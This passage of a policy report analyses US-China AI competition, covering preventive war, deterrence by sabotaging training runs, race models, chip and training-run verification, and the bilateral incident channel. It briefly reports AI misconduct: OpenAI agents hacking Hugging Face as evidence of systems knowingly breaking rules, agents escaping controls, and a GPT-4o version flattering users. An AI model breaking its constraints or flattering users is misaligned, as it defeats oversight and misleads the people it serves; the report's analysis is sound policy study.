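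Waiting to attack can be useful to the observer because the programme might fail. Suppose attacking would do the observer 10 units of harm, a completed weapon would do it 100, and each month there is a 9% chance that the programme collapses or the two sides reach a deal. Waiting another month is better than attacking now as long as the chance of completion that month is below 1%. If new intelligence raises that chance to 3%, attacking now becomes the better choice, although the weapon is no more dangerous than before.

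Chance has a large influence on events, because the programme may advance suddenly and the observer may find out early, late or never. Bas and Coe show that chance alone can produce surprise weapons, repeated crises over suspected progress and wars against programmes that were not close to success. They find that a programme's progress, and foreign estimates of it, explain most historical outcomes.

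They also find that better monitoring can encourage a country to pursue a weapon. The table above shows the same effect. As detection improves from 0% to 70%, the rival arms more often, because the observer becomes less likely to attack when it sees nothing. The rival stops arming only when detection rises above 75%.

Bas and Coe find that deals to end a nuclear programme are most likely when the programme is rudimentary or seems close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, so a country that expects one may refuse an early offer and continue its programme. A government that wants to restrain a rival's AI programme could face the same problem.

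A nuclear weapons programme has recognisable stages, such as producing enough uranium or plutonium, but nobody agrees on the last stage before AI would change the balance of power. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and Perry World House, contains timelines that differ by decades. Sarah Kreps assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

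This uncertainty could make an attack less likely, because a government that can't say when a threat will arrive has trouble arguing that it must strike this month. It could also make a single release cause much more alarm than it should, as happened with K3.

### What the 10% threshold leaves out

An attack may fail, and the victim may retaliate. Including both gives a higher threshold:

probability needed = (cost of attack + chance of retaliation × damage) ÷ (chance the attack works × feared loss)

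| Assumption | Probability needed |
|---|---|
| The attack always works and nobody retaliates | 10% |
| The attack works half the time | 20% |
| It also carries a 10% chance of retaliation costing 300 | 80% |
| The chance of retaliation is 20% instead | Over 100%, so it never pays |

Even a successful attack may only delay the rival. Destroying a data centre leaves the rival's researchers and methods intact, and gives its government a stronger reason to continue in secret. The attacker may also have less drastic options, such as copying the new method, buying more chips or negotiating.

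*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that an AI race would cause a preventive war. Leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power, since both leading countries have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either country taking that risk over work that looks harmless.

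They don't rule out an attack, though. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept Soviet missiles nearby. They think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself at an explosive rate.

Countries have attacked nuclear programmes before. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* covers three decades in which the United States, Israel, Iran and Iraq planned or carried out strikes on programmes in Israel, Iran, Iraq, Syria and North Korea. Most of the targeted countries had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so these cases are weak evidence about a war between the United States and China.

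### Deterrence by sabotage

The threat of preventive action might also be enough to keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a country that tries to build superintelligence alone endangers its rivals, because it might succeed and dominate them, or it might lose control of what it has built. Rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the attempt.

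Rival governments could sabotage a bid for dominance in AI by secretly degrading a training run, launching cyberattacks or physically destroying a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues consider such sabotage relatively easy, so any government that made such a bid should expect it to fail. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and say the leading AI powers are already in it.

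Rivals can respond to each other's progress only if they can see it. A nuclear attack is hard to miss, but a training run that would give a country a decisive lead may look the same from outside as one for the next commercial model. A government may therefore act too late because it waited for proof, or act early and sabotage an ordinary product. Hendrycks and colleagues list watching rival projects and defining when to respond among the problems that have no clean technical solution.

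One reply is that detection doesn't have to be perfect. In the simplified version of Debs and Monteiro's model, the rival never arms if

chance of detection > (gain − cost of arming) ÷ (gain + loss if attacked)

If the rival would gain 100 from a successful attempt, spend 10 on making it and lose 20 from the observer's response if caught, the observer needs to detect at least 75% of attempts to deter it. If the rival would lose 200 instead of 20, detecting 30% would be enough. But a harsher threat is harder to believe. Few people would expect a government to bomb a nuclear power's data centres because it had detected a secret project.

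Katzke and Futerman argue that a bid for superintelligence would be too big to hide. If Chinese intelligence has penetrated every leading American laboratory, as *America's Superintelligence Project* claims, Beijing may see enough to make threats. Much less is public about what Washington can see inside Chinese laboratories, so China could be better able to deter the United States than the United States is to deter China.

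Hendrycks and colleagues propose greater transparency about data centres. They also want governments to spell out in advance how they would escalate, and to put AI data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Brundage would tie threats to agreed safety and security standards. Auditors could check compliance, so a government would be responding to a definite violation instead of a suspicion. Both proposals depend on access that neither country now gives the other.

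Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, lists hardening and concealing AI facilities among the ways to avert an attack. But concealment also hides progress, so a country that protects itself this way may look more threatening. Mueller points out that the victim of a covert attack may be unable to identify the attacker, which weakens the threat of retaliation. A laboratory whose training run failed by accident might suspect sabotage.

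Hendrycks and colleagues cite American plans from the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear programme as a precedent, but the United States didn't carry them out, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The United States held back even though it knew roughly what was coming and China was poor and had no nuclear weapons yet. It would probably be even more reluctant to attack a nuclear-armed China over a project whose purpose it could only guess.

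The threat of sabotage is most plausible as a deterrent against an enormous, purpose-built AI project that everyone can see. It is a much weaker deterrent against gradual progress in data centres that also serve ordinary customers, which is where a state would be more likely to hide a programme.

### Could a lead in AI be decisive?

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to let one country impose its will on its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels. At the lower level, a country could defeat others in most conflicts but could not stop them from using nuclear weapons. It might have a new generation of drones, or a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a rival's critical infrastructure. At the higher level, it could also neutralise their nuclear weapons, for instance by finding every submarine and mobile launcher or by shooting down every missile.

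Fearon's theory explains why a declining country might fight, but in Kreps and colleagues' collection he doubts that AI would let a country destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or defend itself almost perfectly against them. Either would depend on thousands of steps working the first time, without a realistic test.

The rival would also respond, perhaps by adding decoys, cutting its command systems off from outside networks or smuggling weapons into the other country. Submarines that could no longer hide in the oceans could move to large inland lakes. North Korea, with a tiny economy and relatively few warheads, already deters an American invasion. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AI would not allow a country to conquer a nuclear power.

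He also thinks good ideas turn into military power slowly. If AI designed a superb drone swarm, a country would still have to build factories, organise production and retrain its forces, while different parts of its government disagreed. If a country led in AI by seven months and needed three years to field a new weapon, its rival would have equally capable models 29 months before the weapon was ready.

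Cyberattacks are the main exception, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Fearon accepts that a country could gain a lot in the short run if it alone could disable an enemy's military networks and find every intruder in its own, though he isn't sure this is realistic. If both sides had such tools, neither could be confident that its own systems would work, which might make both slower to start a war.

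Theft may also erase a lead quickly. Brundage says that the leading companies are far from ready to stop skilled state attackers from stealing their models, so other countries would not be far behind the United States. Their main limit would be the computing power to adapt and run what they stole, which is a considerable limit given the American lead in chips. With a stolen model, China would match the United States in quality but could run far fewer copies.

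Most of the evidence favours Fearon on nuclear weapons. His argument based on slow production is less secure, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect superintelligence to speed up all military innovation, possibly including the factories. The central disagreement is over how much it could speed these up, and no available measurement would settle it.

A mistaken fear can still be dangerous. Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of what it can actually do. Brundage warns that a country that thought its nuclear deterrent was about to fail could feel compelled to strike first. Fearon thinks a planned attack of this kind is unlikely and worries more about an existing crisis in which each side fears the other will strike.

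Taiwan is the most obvious place for such a crisis. It makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Beijing claims it as Chinese territory. Fearon suggests that better targeting could help a state seize territory, and gives the example of China trying to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Forecasters should therefore put the risk of conflict higher if a surprise comes during a confrontation over Taiwan than if it comes in a quiet year.

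### Could faster development be safer?

Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell what their rivals have or intend. Similar uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, early in the nuclear era. If AGI arrives sooner and governments can see it coming, they will spend less time uncertain about each other.

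She also expects AGI to help. It could simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanction, and warn leaders about consequences they had missed. Governments and companies could run separate systems but share methods for testing them, so that rivals would at least make similar forecasts of how a crisis would develop.

The first part of her argument can be illustrated with a 2% chance of a serious crisis each year, which gives a total risk of 33% over 20 years and 10% over five. Faster development that shortened the period from 20 years to five would therefore reduce the total risk unless it raised the yearly chance to almost 8%.

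Brundage gives reasons to expect a large rise in risk. Faster development leaves less time to make systems safe and secure, and less time for governments to understand each change. The risk may also continue after AGI arrives, whereas Kreps's argument is strongest if AGI's arrival settles the competition between countries.

Her argument depends even more on rivals being able to see each other's progress. She assumes that governments and competing companies can observe test results, the scale of training and other signs of capability, though she acknowledges that an open country could lose out to a secretive one and that China might prefer secrecy. Decoupling makes openness less likely, and faster development in secret would make outside estimates go out of date sooner. She makes a good case for faster development that rivals can observe, but current policy in both countries does little to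 make development observable.

### What is likelier than war

Most of the damage from a surprise would not depend on anyone holding any of the four beliefs that lead to preventive action. The investors who sold Nvidia shares after DeepSeek released R1, for example, did not need to believe that China was about to dominate other countries.

New controls, such as Washington's restrictions on Anthropic's models, are much easier to impose than an attack is to launch, and they can come within weeks. They also leave each side knowing less about the other, which makes the next surprise more likely.

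A surprise would also increase the pressure to release models quickly and do less safety work. Brundage writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their policies in 2025 that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months.

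Better testing methods could explain part of this change. Brundage replies that companies would then be fixing more known problems before release, yet OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. His evidence mostly concerns competition among American companies, so it doesn't show how much a Chinese leap would add to the pressure. Companies also don't always give in to that pressure. OpenAI, for example, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra two months after K3 came out.

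Governments may also respond by pushing for speed. In 2024, before R1, a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. A surprise would strengthen the argument for such a programme. Rendall and colleagues say that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. An openly declared American race could persuade Beijing to join.

Rushed systems could also cause an international incident by accident. OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face, which Rendall and colleagues cite as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. If similar agents broke into a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have to decide within hours or days whether an American company had lost control of its software or the United States had attacked.

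## Whether rivals should know more about each other

A government that saw more of its rival's AI development could more easily tell an accident from an attack. It would also face fewer sudden leaps, because hidden leads would be smaller. But openness is also dangerous, because two governments that discover they are almost level may each give up safety work to win.

Economists and political scientists study this trade-off with mathematical models of technology races, in which competitors choose how much safety to give up for speed. The modellers vary what the competitors know about each other and see how the risk of disaster changes.

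### When the best performer always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

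Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, while a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose two teams know that the leader's capability is 0.3 higher, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose full safety, the laggard could overtake it by dropping its own safety just below 0.7. The laggard would accept the risk, because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader can only rule this out by lowering its own safety to 0.3, at which point the laggard could not win even with no safety at all. In general:

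leader's safety = lead in capability ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

A lead of 0.3 therefore means a 70% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.9 means a 10% chance. In a closer race, the leader can take fewer safety precautions without being overtaken.

For two teams, their formulas give these average risks of disaster:

| Enmity | Highest possible capability | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both capabilities |
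|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row, because a team that knows neither its own ability nor its rivals' can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this state in 2013, when teams knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Today's leading developers know far more about their own abilities, so the realistic choice is between the last two columns.

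Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information increases the danger, except when the teams are less hostile and cutting corners matters more than skill. In that case, keeping capabilities private is riskier than publishing them, because a weak team that knows only its own weakness cuts safety in the hope of winning, and it may win if its rival is weak too.

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. In the middle row, the risk under full information rises from 23% with two teams to 45% with five.

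### When luck can decide the race

In real research the stronger side sometimes loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, keep most of the earlier set-up but turn a lead in performance into a chance of winning:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(decisiveness × lead))

Decisiveness is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 has very different effects at different levels of it:

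| Decisiveness | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 6 | 77% |
| 20 | 98% |

The formula also shows why a close race gives both sides an incentive to cut safety. At a decisiveness of 20, a state in a tied race that lowers its safety by 0.05 raises its chance of winning from 50% to 73%. Its rival has the same incentive. If both do this, each is back at 50%, but the winner is 5 percentage points more likely to cause a disaster.

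A state that knows it is 0.5 behind has little reason to make the same cut, because its chance of winning would be only about 0.01% even then. At a decisiveness of 1, the cut would raise a tied state's chance of winning only from 50% to 51%.

Learning about a rival can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous. States compete less when they discover a wide gap in capabilities, but cut safety when they discover a narrow one. Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated races at an enmity of 0.9 to see which effect was stronger. When decisiveness was below about 6, the race was safer if both sides' capabilities were public than if each side knew only its own. Above that level, making capabilities public made the race riskier.

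Nobody has measured the decisiveness of the AI race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low early in a technology's development and high near the end, when developers know what works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was feasible. American spending on the bomb reached 0.4% of GDP in 1944.

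In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that hype about language models could make governments race needlessly, since experts thought human-level AI was decades away. Progress has since been fast and fairly predictable, which suggests that a small lead does more to decide the race than they had in mind. However, followers have repeatedly matched the leaders within months, so small leads have not yet brought a lasting advantage. If small leads come to matter more as AI advances, openness is safer now than it will be near the end of the race, when each government will most want to see what its rival is doing.

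They illustrate the model with four historical cases:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities private** | South Africa's nuclear weapons: low risk | Missile race of the 1950s: high risk |
| **Capabilities public** | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret by 1990, and no rival started a race in response. The United States believed it was far behind in the missile race and built more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965.

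These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit. Even so, the missile race fits awkwardly, because the American fear of a missile gap was wrong, and states in the model may lack information about a rival but never believe anything false about it. Openness has an extra advantage when fears are exaggerated. For example, better information might have calmed Washington's alarm over Kimi K3.

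The basic model also counts only the winner's safety, but American and Chinese laboratories both run risky systems regardless of which country is ahead. When the loser's safety matters too, the risk rises no matter what the states know about each other, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution.

A laggard's behaviour also depends on how hostile the rivals are. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard does not deploy a risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is close behind will deploy it anyway, and the shared risk then falls if the laggard draws level. The paper also finds that making a technology safer can reduce risk less than expected, because states respond by taking other risks.

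### Restraint when progress is hidden

Both race models end with a single winner, so neither side can respond to what the other has done. When rivals compete for years, information can also let each side slow down on condition that the other does.

Fudenberg and Koh model this with two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI, from a pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research or in public institutions, rises at a fixed pace slower than full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold, a disaster could occur that would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

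Both firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high, they can keep development from outpacing safety work. At levels in between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

They then add the fixed lag before a firm notices that its rival has broken a shared slow pace. During that lag, the rival builds a hidden lead. The firm can then punish it by racing too, but cannot close the gap. A longer lag allows a bigger lead and so makes cheating more tempting.

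Suppose, for illustration, that safety advances at half of full speed and the yearly risk is constant above the threshold. Developing at full speed raises a firm's own profits by about 20% a year and lowers its rival's by about 10%, and firms discount future profits by 30% a year. The formula then gives the longest lag at which restraint can last:

| Yearly risk of disaster above the threshold | Longest lag |
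|---|---|
| Below 5% | None; both race even with no lag |
| 5.5% | 5 months |
| 6% | 11 months |
| 7.5% | 32 months |
| 9% | 6 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

Transparency makes a difference only in the middle rows, because firms that think the risk is small will race however well they can see each other, and firms that think it is very large can hold back without seeing each other. Even in the middle rows, transparency makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two firms that each expect the other to race will both race, whatever the lag.

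Fudenberg and Koh built the model for companies and write only that it "might also apply to US-China AI competition". A government would also count its citizens' losses in a disaster, which should make restraint easier. But the firms in the model know how long the lag is, while the US government doesn't know how long Chinese laboratories keep their models private.

### An experiment on falling behind

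Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simulated AI race. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to run a company developing a technology. Their main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs.

In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved the player forward by one step and an unsafe choice by 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also paid more: 2.4 units against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 respectively for safe choices. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

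The winner could also lose everything. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The results did not support the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Participants chose the unsafe option about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and 64% of the time in the 10% group, which the researchers added later. A figure caption in the paper reverses the direction of this last difference, apparently by mistake. Participants' risk tolerance, measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

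In unplanned analyses, the rival's last move did predict participants' choices. The odds that a participant would choose the unsafe option were 2.4 times as high when the rival had just done so, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. But in the model the researchers had registered in advance, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safely, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by 26%, which would reduce a 50% chance to 43%. That result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.11) if the analysis leaves out participants' first-round choices. After participants had chosen the unsafe option themselves, the estimated effect was reversed, and those further ahead were slightly more likely to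 choose it again.

Players could see their rival's choices, earnings and position throughout, so the experiment can't show whether secrecy would have made them safer. Only the winner bore the risk, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. The most useful result is that people seem to copy a rival's restraint as well as its recklessness. If governments do the same, they may react differently to learning how carefully a rival tests its models than to learning how good the models are.

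### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could also persuade a laggard not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology by offering to share other discoveries. Stafford and Trager (2022) model this bargain in *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries don't divert it to weapons.

A promise of money may fail because the leader could stop paying once the laggard was no longer a threat. Shared knowledge leaves the laggard able to resume the race, so the leader has a reason to keep its word. Stafford and Trager find that the bargain doesn't need perfect monitoring. But when the rewards of winning are high, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. Presumably a laggard close behind would rather try to win, and one far behind poses too little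 threat to the leader.

A gap of about seven months might be in the right range, though the two governments would first have to agree on its size. Washington would also have to share useful technology with a country it is withholding chips from. The offer is worth less to Chinese companies if they already get much of what they want through distillation and smuggling.

### The American–Chinese incident channel

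At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to create a direct channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, quotes both governments' statements. The American statement refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese one refers to AI.

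In November the governments were still setting up the channel. In a speech that month, Treasury Secretary Bessent described it as a way for either side to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Trump and Xi were due to develop the idea further at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November.

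Before that meeting, the basic terms were unclear. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether the text defined an incident and who would sit at each end of the hotline. An incident might be a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and each would concern different officials. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, called a hotline potentially "a step in the right direction", but said it was unclear how either government would convince the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not deliberate.

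A denial alone would do little. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 20% chance that an intrusion was an attack, and Washington calls to say it was an accident. An innocent government would always say this, and a guilty one would say it 90% of the time, so the call would lower Beijing's estimate only to 18%. If Washington also provided technical records that a guilty government could fake convincingly only 20% of the time, the estimate would fall to 4%.

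Those records would expose secrets, however. To show that its agents had escaped by accident, an American company might have to reveal how they got out, what they could do and which of its controls had failed. A government that feared revealing such details would report late or vaguely. Rivals would also learn little about each other's ordinary progress through the channel, because it is used only after something has gone wrong.

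Exchanging test methods would disclose less about particular models, but it would show what each side tests for and what it leaves out. Some tests for cyber or biological danger would also be useful to an attacker, so the governments might have to share general methods and keep the questions secret. If both later published results from the same tests, they would learn how close they were to each other. The race models suggest this could be dangerous near the end of a decisive race.

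Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk. But he told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### Checking chips and training runs

An agreement to limit AI would need a way to check that both sides were keeping to it. The least intrusive way is to count chips. Each country would declare its data centres and the chips in them, and inspectors would compare those declarations with purchase records, electricity use and what they found on site.

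This would show how much computing power a rival has, but not how the rival has used it. It could still ease tensions, because the American lead in computing power is much wider than the gap between the two countries' best models. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, states compete less when they discover that the gap between them is wide.

The declarations would have drawbacks for both countries. China would have to account for smuggled chips, and Washington could use the information to find the smugglers. American companies might have to identify the customers who rent their machines. Each country would also be giving its rival a list of targets if the rival ever considered preventive action.

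Counting chips can't show whether a data centre is training a new model or serving customers. To let inspectors check, developers could save copies of a model at regular points during training, along with records of the data and calculations used between those points. Inspectors would then rerun some segments and check whether they got the same result.

Inspectors would need to rerun only part of a training run. Suppose a developer divides a run into 1,000 segments and falsifies 50 of them. Inspectors who rerun 50 segments chosen at random have about a 93% chance of catching at least one false segment, using 5% of the original computing power. Comparing the results is harder in practice, because different machines can give slightly different results for the same calculation.

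This check would expose far more than a chip count would. The records contain the training data, the design of the model and the methods that make training efficient, the secrets a competitor most wants. An inspector might memorise an important method. The two countries could instead run the check on a sealed computer that reports only whether the results match, but they would have to build it together or find another way to trust it.

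Reruns also can't detect an undeclared training run, such as one on chips a country had secretly diverted. Any fixed limit on compute would weaken as methods improved. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, the two countries would have to cut the limit to a ninth of its original level after two years to hold capability steady.

### Evaluators inside laboratories

An evaluator working inside a laboratory could see how capable its unreleased models are, which a chip count would not show. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example through an embedded evaluator such as METR. That would shorten or remove the lag before rivals learn of progress, so a firm that abandoned a slow pace could no longer build a large lead unnoticed.

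The idea has become more topical since Amodei called in September 2026 for developers to slow down so that safety research can catch up. The heads of other American companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, soon said they supported this. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits.

An evaluator who reported only when a model passed an agreed danger level would reveal little about how the developer had built it. A full set of scores would be more informative, but it would also show a rival which skills to work on and how close the race was. Even for the short report, the evaluator would need wide access to the laboratory, and so would be a tempting target for spies and other companies.

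Two American companies might trust the same evaluator, but Washington and Beijing probably would not. Chinese officials would have little reason to believe an American organisation's report on an American laboratory, and neither government seems likely to let the other's staff into its leading companies. Teams drawn from both countries, or a body from a third country, might be more credible, though both governments would still worry about spying.

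Opening only the American laboratories would leave most of the problem unsolved. An evaluator at OpenAI would stop OpenAI from racing ahead unseen, but DeepSeek would still be tempted to do so. Chinese developers would also learn how far ahead the Americans were without giving up anything in return, though this could make Beijing less likely to be caught off guard.

### The case against arms control for AI

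Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that AI arms control rests on a "category error". Arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number. AI is a general-purpose technology, and the same model can draft a legal brief, a phishing campaign and a protein design without any change an inspector could see. They think computing time, model parameters and engineering talent are equally unsuited to caps.

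They also think an agreement would favour China. American companies would obey it because American courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would allow Chinese companies to cheat. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor compliance with arms treaties. They add that China would benefit if everyone else slowed down, since it is behind.

Stafford and Trager's most relevant precedent is Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology. Some of the technology and trained staff later ended up in weapons programmes. This is a serious objection to the bargain they propose, because knowledge that a leader shares for peaceful use may help a laggard with the technology it promised to give up.

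Dodge and Hochberg are most convincing about finished models, which anyone can copy and which can switch tasks without leaving a trace. Their argument about hardware is weaker. They say inspectors can't usefully count chips, yet they want Washington to enforce strict export controls, including on chips already in circulation. The tracking problems that would prevent governments from verifying a treaty would also make it hard to keep chips from China. Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that current enforcement is leaky.

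The treaties the paper cites also tried to limit something that one party badly wanted. The paper discloses that Claude 4.7 wrote most of the part containing the argument about inspection, and that its authors edited it. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but the argument doesn't address narrower measures, such as a hotline or an exchange of test methods, which don't limit anyone's AI.

Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the United States should go "as quickly as possible". In the race models this behaviour causes disasters, though the models assume that speed reduces safety and that a disaster would hurt both sides. Someone who thinks the risk of disaster is small, or that Chinese dominance would be almost as bad, could accept the models and still agree with Dodge and Hochberg.

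## Organising warning and preparation

A government can prepare for a rival's leap without the rival's consent, but its own leaders may ignore warnings of it. In *Surprise Attack*, Richard Betts studied cases such as Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab–Israeli conflicts. He concluded that surprise attacks succeed because political leaders don't believe the warnings, not because intelligence services fail to give them.

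In 1950, the United States picked up many signs that China was about to enter the Korean War. But General MacArthur and his staff thought it would be irrational for China to do so and refused to act, as War on the Rocks recounts.

Some technological surprises come from wrong estimates rather than from leaders' disbelief. The CIA's estimate of the Soviet atomic bomb was wrong, so Truman would have been surprised in 1949 even if he had believed it. A government needs good estimates as well as leaders who act on them.

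### Where warnings get lost

Much of what is known about the most capable AI never reaches government analysts. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), companies keep a lot of it secret from competitors, and what they publish circulates mainly among experts. The few briefings officials get tend to be general and sanitised. Langan Riekhof and Lin blame this kind of separation for Washington's surprise at DeepSeek.

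Analysts then have to get the attention of busy people. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) recalls that even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff he never had time to read all the intelligence relevant to his work.

Leaders can also trust the wrong kind of evidence. Before the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, officials dismissed signs of an attack because finished intelligence reports had played down the chance of war. In the Cyprus crisis a year later, American decision makers made the opposite mistake by focusing on the latest raw reports instead of careful analysis. Telling leaders to trust their analysts more would have helped only in the Cyprus crisis.

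Finally, a leader may believe a warning but wait for certainty before acting. In his foreword to a book on Pearl Harbor, the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people fail to rise to an occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion", which is usually too late (quoted in SKMurphy, *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018).

Leaders sometimes act without using their analysts' work. The US government's AI testers seem to have examined one of Anthropic's models days before Washington put Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export control. Their results apparently had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

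### Who watches foreign AI

Those testers work for CAISI, the centre that evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. It is now called CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that Trump had ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the center's mandate, which includes assessing rivals' AI systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition. The center also looks for backdoors hidden in foreign models.

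By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It can therefore compare a new Chinese model with unreleased American ones. That gives it a better estimate of the gap between the two countries' models than any public index, although it can't test unreleased Chinese models.

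The centre is small and unstable. The White House removed one director after four days in April 2026, and his successor resigned after three months. The head of its parent institute now runs both. The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Transformer also counts part of a government loan, which brings this year's total to about $15 million, and puts Britain's funding at almost six times that. Both comparisons put British spending at roughly $80–90 million.

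The centre has also stopped publishing its research. Transformer dates the halt to June, but results on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July, so the halt may not have covered Chinese models at first. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. Officials can still read unpublished results, but allies and companies no longer get the warning, and outside experts can't check the work.

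In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official cited coordination problems. The move could get warnings to the president faster, but critics fear that it would let politics shape the findings. Any such interference would be easier to spot if the centre resumed publishing its results.

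A US law enacted in December 2025 required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee must assess how adversaries could develop and use AI, including any pursuit of AGI, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. It expires at the end of 2027. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the text.

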